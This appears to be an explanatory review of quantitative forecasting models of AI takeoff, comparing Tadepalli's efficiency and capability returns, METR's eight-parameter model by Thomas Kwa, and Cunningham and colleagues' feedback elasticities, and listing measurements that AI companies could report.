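These decisions affect a takeoff forecast differently. Withholding a model from the public does not necessarily slow research if the company's own staff can still use it. Pausing training delays the next model, and pausing the use of the most capable models for research also removes their help.

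Getting a calendar date from the AI Futures Model therefore requires a separate forecast of how long companies or governments will hold development back. If a pause delays a milestone, this also wouldn't show that the model had overestimated the rate of technical progress.

A pause in training could delay later milestones by less than the length of the pause. If a company stopped training for a year but kept installing chips at the recent rate for the largest sites, it would resume with about three times as much computing power. Its researchers could then run more experiments and train larger models, so takeoff would start later but could go faster.

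## Which uncertain rates matter most to whether takeoff is fast?

A takeoff forecast combines many uncertain rates, some of which hardly affect the result. Tadepalli built a model to find out which rates determine whether a software intelligence explosion is possible.

### Why two kinds of progress are necessary

Many economic models add all research effort into one total, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

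His model instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. He defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, so an AI that starts writing cleaner code with the same compute has become more efficient, not more capable.

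If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck because they still have to do the tasks AI can't. With the model's central values, unlimited AI labor on half of the tasks would raise research effort only about 6-fold. Unlimited AI labor on 90% of the tasks would raise it about 370-fold.

If only AI capability improves, a fixed number of chips supplies a fixed amount of AI labor, and each newly automated task spreads that labor more thinly. If the chips supply as much labor as the human staff, total research effort can at most double, however many tasks AI can do.

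An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff > 1

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff) > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Both returns are versions of r, one measuring the growth of efficiency and the other the growth of the limit that human tasks impose on research.

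Eth and Davidson start from AI that can already do all AI research, so they don't need a condition on capability. In Tadepalli's model, some human tasks always remain, but their share can keep shrinking toward zero.

### Estimating the efficiency returns

The efficiency that matters here is the cost of running AI researchers, not the cost of training them. Only one of Tadepalli's four sources measures that, so he gives it half the weight and divides the rest equally:

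| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor | Continuous rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, without hardware gains | 3.22x | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute, language models | 2.7x | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute, image recognition | 2.5x | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09x | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 2.5x | 0.92 | |

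Staff at frontier laboratories has grown at a continuous rate of about 0.86 a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The result is close to 1 partly because of the last source. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the returns to 1.26. Using only the price estimate would raise them to 1.36, but that estimate comes from a few open models over less than two years.

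The interval is also narrower than the evidence justifies. Tadepalli averages the margins of error within each source but doesn't add the disagreement between sources. His range for efficiency progress runs from 0.42 to 2.02, so the simulations almost never use a rate as low as the 0.09 he includes in the average. Anson Ho's best guess for training efficiency, 10x a year, is 2.30 on this scale, above the top of his range.

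### Estimating the capability returns

There is no public list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the share it can do from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task that takes a person less time than its horizon and none that take longer. He then estimates how much of the work consists of tasks of each length.

On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He counts only the 46% of that growth that he attributes to software, because growth in training compute wouldn't contribute in an explosion with fixed chips. With σ at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

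This looks comfortably above 1, but there is little data on long tasks. The 60% comes from only 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns would have been about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most research and are easier to score, so the horizon may overstate how much real work AI can take over.

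### An explosion in half of the simulations

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (software intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

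An explosion in this sense can also be slow, because it requires only that progress keep accelerating. If the lower of the two returns were 1.07, the pace of progress would eventually double only once for each 20,000-fold increase in cumulative research. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that with an r of 1.2 to 1.9, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else limited it. Predicting whether takeoff will be fast therefore requires estimating how far the returns exceed 1, as well as whether they do.

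### The rate that matters most

Tadepalli then calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if forecasters learned the true value of each input:

| Input | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| How research work divides between short and long tasks | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 2% |
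| Share of time-horizon growth that comes from software | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | less than 1% |
| Everything except efficiency progress, together | 24% |

The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. For example, a middling rate of efficiency progress is enough for an explosion if the staff grew slowly but not if it grew quickly. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

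These percentages depend on how uncertain Tadepalli thinks each input is. The top of his range for efficiency progress is almost 5 times the bottom, while the top of his range for staff growth is only 1.8 times the bottom. Lifland's guess that the field's staff was growing 50% a year is well below that range and would raise the efficiency returns to about 2.3. With a wider range, staff growth would probably account for more of the uncertainty. Tadepalli also compares rates from different periods. His staff data begin in late 2022, after much of the progress in his training-efficiency sources had happened.

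If efficiency returns are close to 1, small changes in them could have large effects. Tadepalli points out that reducing them by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the central case. A government that wanted to slow AI progress might therefore restrict efficiency improvements first. But the true returns could be 2, in which case a 6% reduction would accomplish very little.

### What is missing from the model

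The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

A simple correction is to count experiment compute as part of research effort. This raises the growth of that effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, because chips have multiplied faster than staff, and lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the top of his range for staff growth, so his simulations include some of this effect, but they don't model the possibility that a shortage of experiments stops progress.

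The model also omits factors that could make takeoff faster than its results suggest. It treats an AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient at choosing experiments, so it can't represent the AI Futures Project's taste-only singularity. It also can't represent what happens after AI takes over the last human task.

### METR's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR built a model in February 2026 that includes experiment compute. He based it on the AI Futures Model but reduced the number of parameters from 33 to 8. The two equations, without their constants, are:

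growth of software efficiency = (staff / (1 − f))^a × compute^c / (software efficiency)^β

f = a share that rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 toward 1 as effective compute grows

The share f is the fraction of AI research that AI can automate. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of research has the same effect as doubling the staff. Kwa deliberately slowed progress in the model by assuming that AI never automates everything, that extra work on automated tasks can't replace human work on the others, and that research taste isn't a separate skill.

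The simulations are based on the assumptions that AI could automate 25% to 50% of research in January 2026 and that software efficiency was improving 5x a year. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

Kwa wanted to avoid the AI Futures Model's dependence on time horizons, because the assumed shape of the time-horizon trend can move the predicted date of the model's coding milestone by about two decades. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that shape well. He thinks rough measurements of how much AI speeds up work would constrain a forecast more tightly.

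Kwa's forecast date depends most on β, which determines how quickly improvements get harder to find, and on how much effective compute has to grow before AI can automate more of the work. He assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The split between labor and compute in research matters little because he expects both to grow quickly. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of his range, the median date is only 2034.

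That stability depends on the growing supply of chips. If staff and chips were fixed, a 1% gain in software efficiency would raise research effort by 0.23% at the most favorable values in Kwa's ranges, while the growing difficulty of research would cancel at least 0.3%, so progress would always slow down. In Tadepalli's terms, the capability returns would be at most 0.78, and about 0.1 in the middle of the ranges, compared with his 3.45.

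The main reason for this gap is that Kwa counts compute as a research input and gives labor only 12% to 35% of the weight. He also allows no substitution between tasks and expects automation to spread more slowly as AI improves. In his model, automating 99% of research multiplies effective staff by 100, but for the same reasons it makes research only about 2.6 times as fast on the same chips.

The two sensitivity analyses therefore disagree about automation. Tadepalli finds that the rates behind the capability returns hardly matter, but that holds only if those returns are far above 1. If experiments limit research as much as Kwa assumes, we couldn't tell from better efficiency data alone whether an explosion is possible.

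### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues measure how strongly one improvement in AI leads to the next by multiplying three elasticities, instead of modeling each research task. Each elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

| What responds to what | Central value |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency to research effort, after allowing for growing difficulty | 1, because both have grown about 3x a year |
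| AI capability to algorithmic efficiency | 6.5, from models trained with different amounts of compute |
| Research effort to AI capability | Almost no direct evidence |

Progress can keep accelerating with fixed staff and chips only if the product exceeds 1, so the missing elasticity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition of capability, this means each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

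The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them 4 times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. Meeting the threshold at every point would have required an almost 12-fold gain.

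But an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the feedback would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening, partly because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The conclusion also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 10x a year instead of 3x, with research effort growing as before, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the observed 9% would exceed it. The same uncertainty dominates Tadepalli's results, although he considers the cost of running AI, while Cunningham and colleagues consider the cost of training it.

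Another proposed way to estimate the missing elasticity starts with the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The estimate is that share multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3, a range based on an older study of how well extra running time substitutes for a better model. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. There are no public data on how much companies spend on this.

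Evidence from one optimization task suggests that spending more on AI agents wouldn't help much yet. METR researchers compared people and agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply but had nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy discoveries.

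Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce generally superhuman AI, because AI could become very good at tasks with clear scores, such as making code run faster, without improving as much elsewhere. Such progress could also end abruptly. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, for example, further research can at most double its speed.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

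AI companies hold most of the missing data. Tadepalli mainly wants better measurements of the efficiency of frontier models, which outsiders have to infer from the prices of open models. A company could run its old and new models on the same tasks and report how much compute each needs to reach a given score. Chan and colleagues rate this kind of measurement as moderately to highly feasible, depending on whether the company has to train or test additional models.

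| Measurement | What it would help estimate | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to train and run models at a fixed score | Efficiency progress | AI companies; outside researchers for open models |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Growth of research effort; strength of feedback | AI companies |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Growth of research staff | AI companies; outside researchers using public records |
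| Share of each research task that AI does | Growth of capability | AI companies |
| Productivity with successive AI models | How much each improvement speeds up research | METR and similar groups, working with companies |

Anthropic rated AI's role in 378 kinds of research task, weighted by staff time, but published only the totals. If it released the ratings for each task over several years, Tadepalli could estimate capability growth directly instead of relying on the length of METR's test tasks.

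Separating the effects of labor and compute would require an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which they acknowledge would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labor instead of human labor would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though this would yield opinions rather than experimental results.

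Kwa suggests giving older AI models the jobs that people now assign to newer ones, which would show how quickly automation spreads as AI improves. Evaluators could also repeat a productivity study with each new generation of AI models. A single study measures how much AI helps at one moment, but takeoff models require an estimate of how fast that help is growing.

Companies may not want competitors to see their spending or staffing. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly release only industry-wide totals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose coauthors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that governments consider requiring standardized reports. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify which figures to report.
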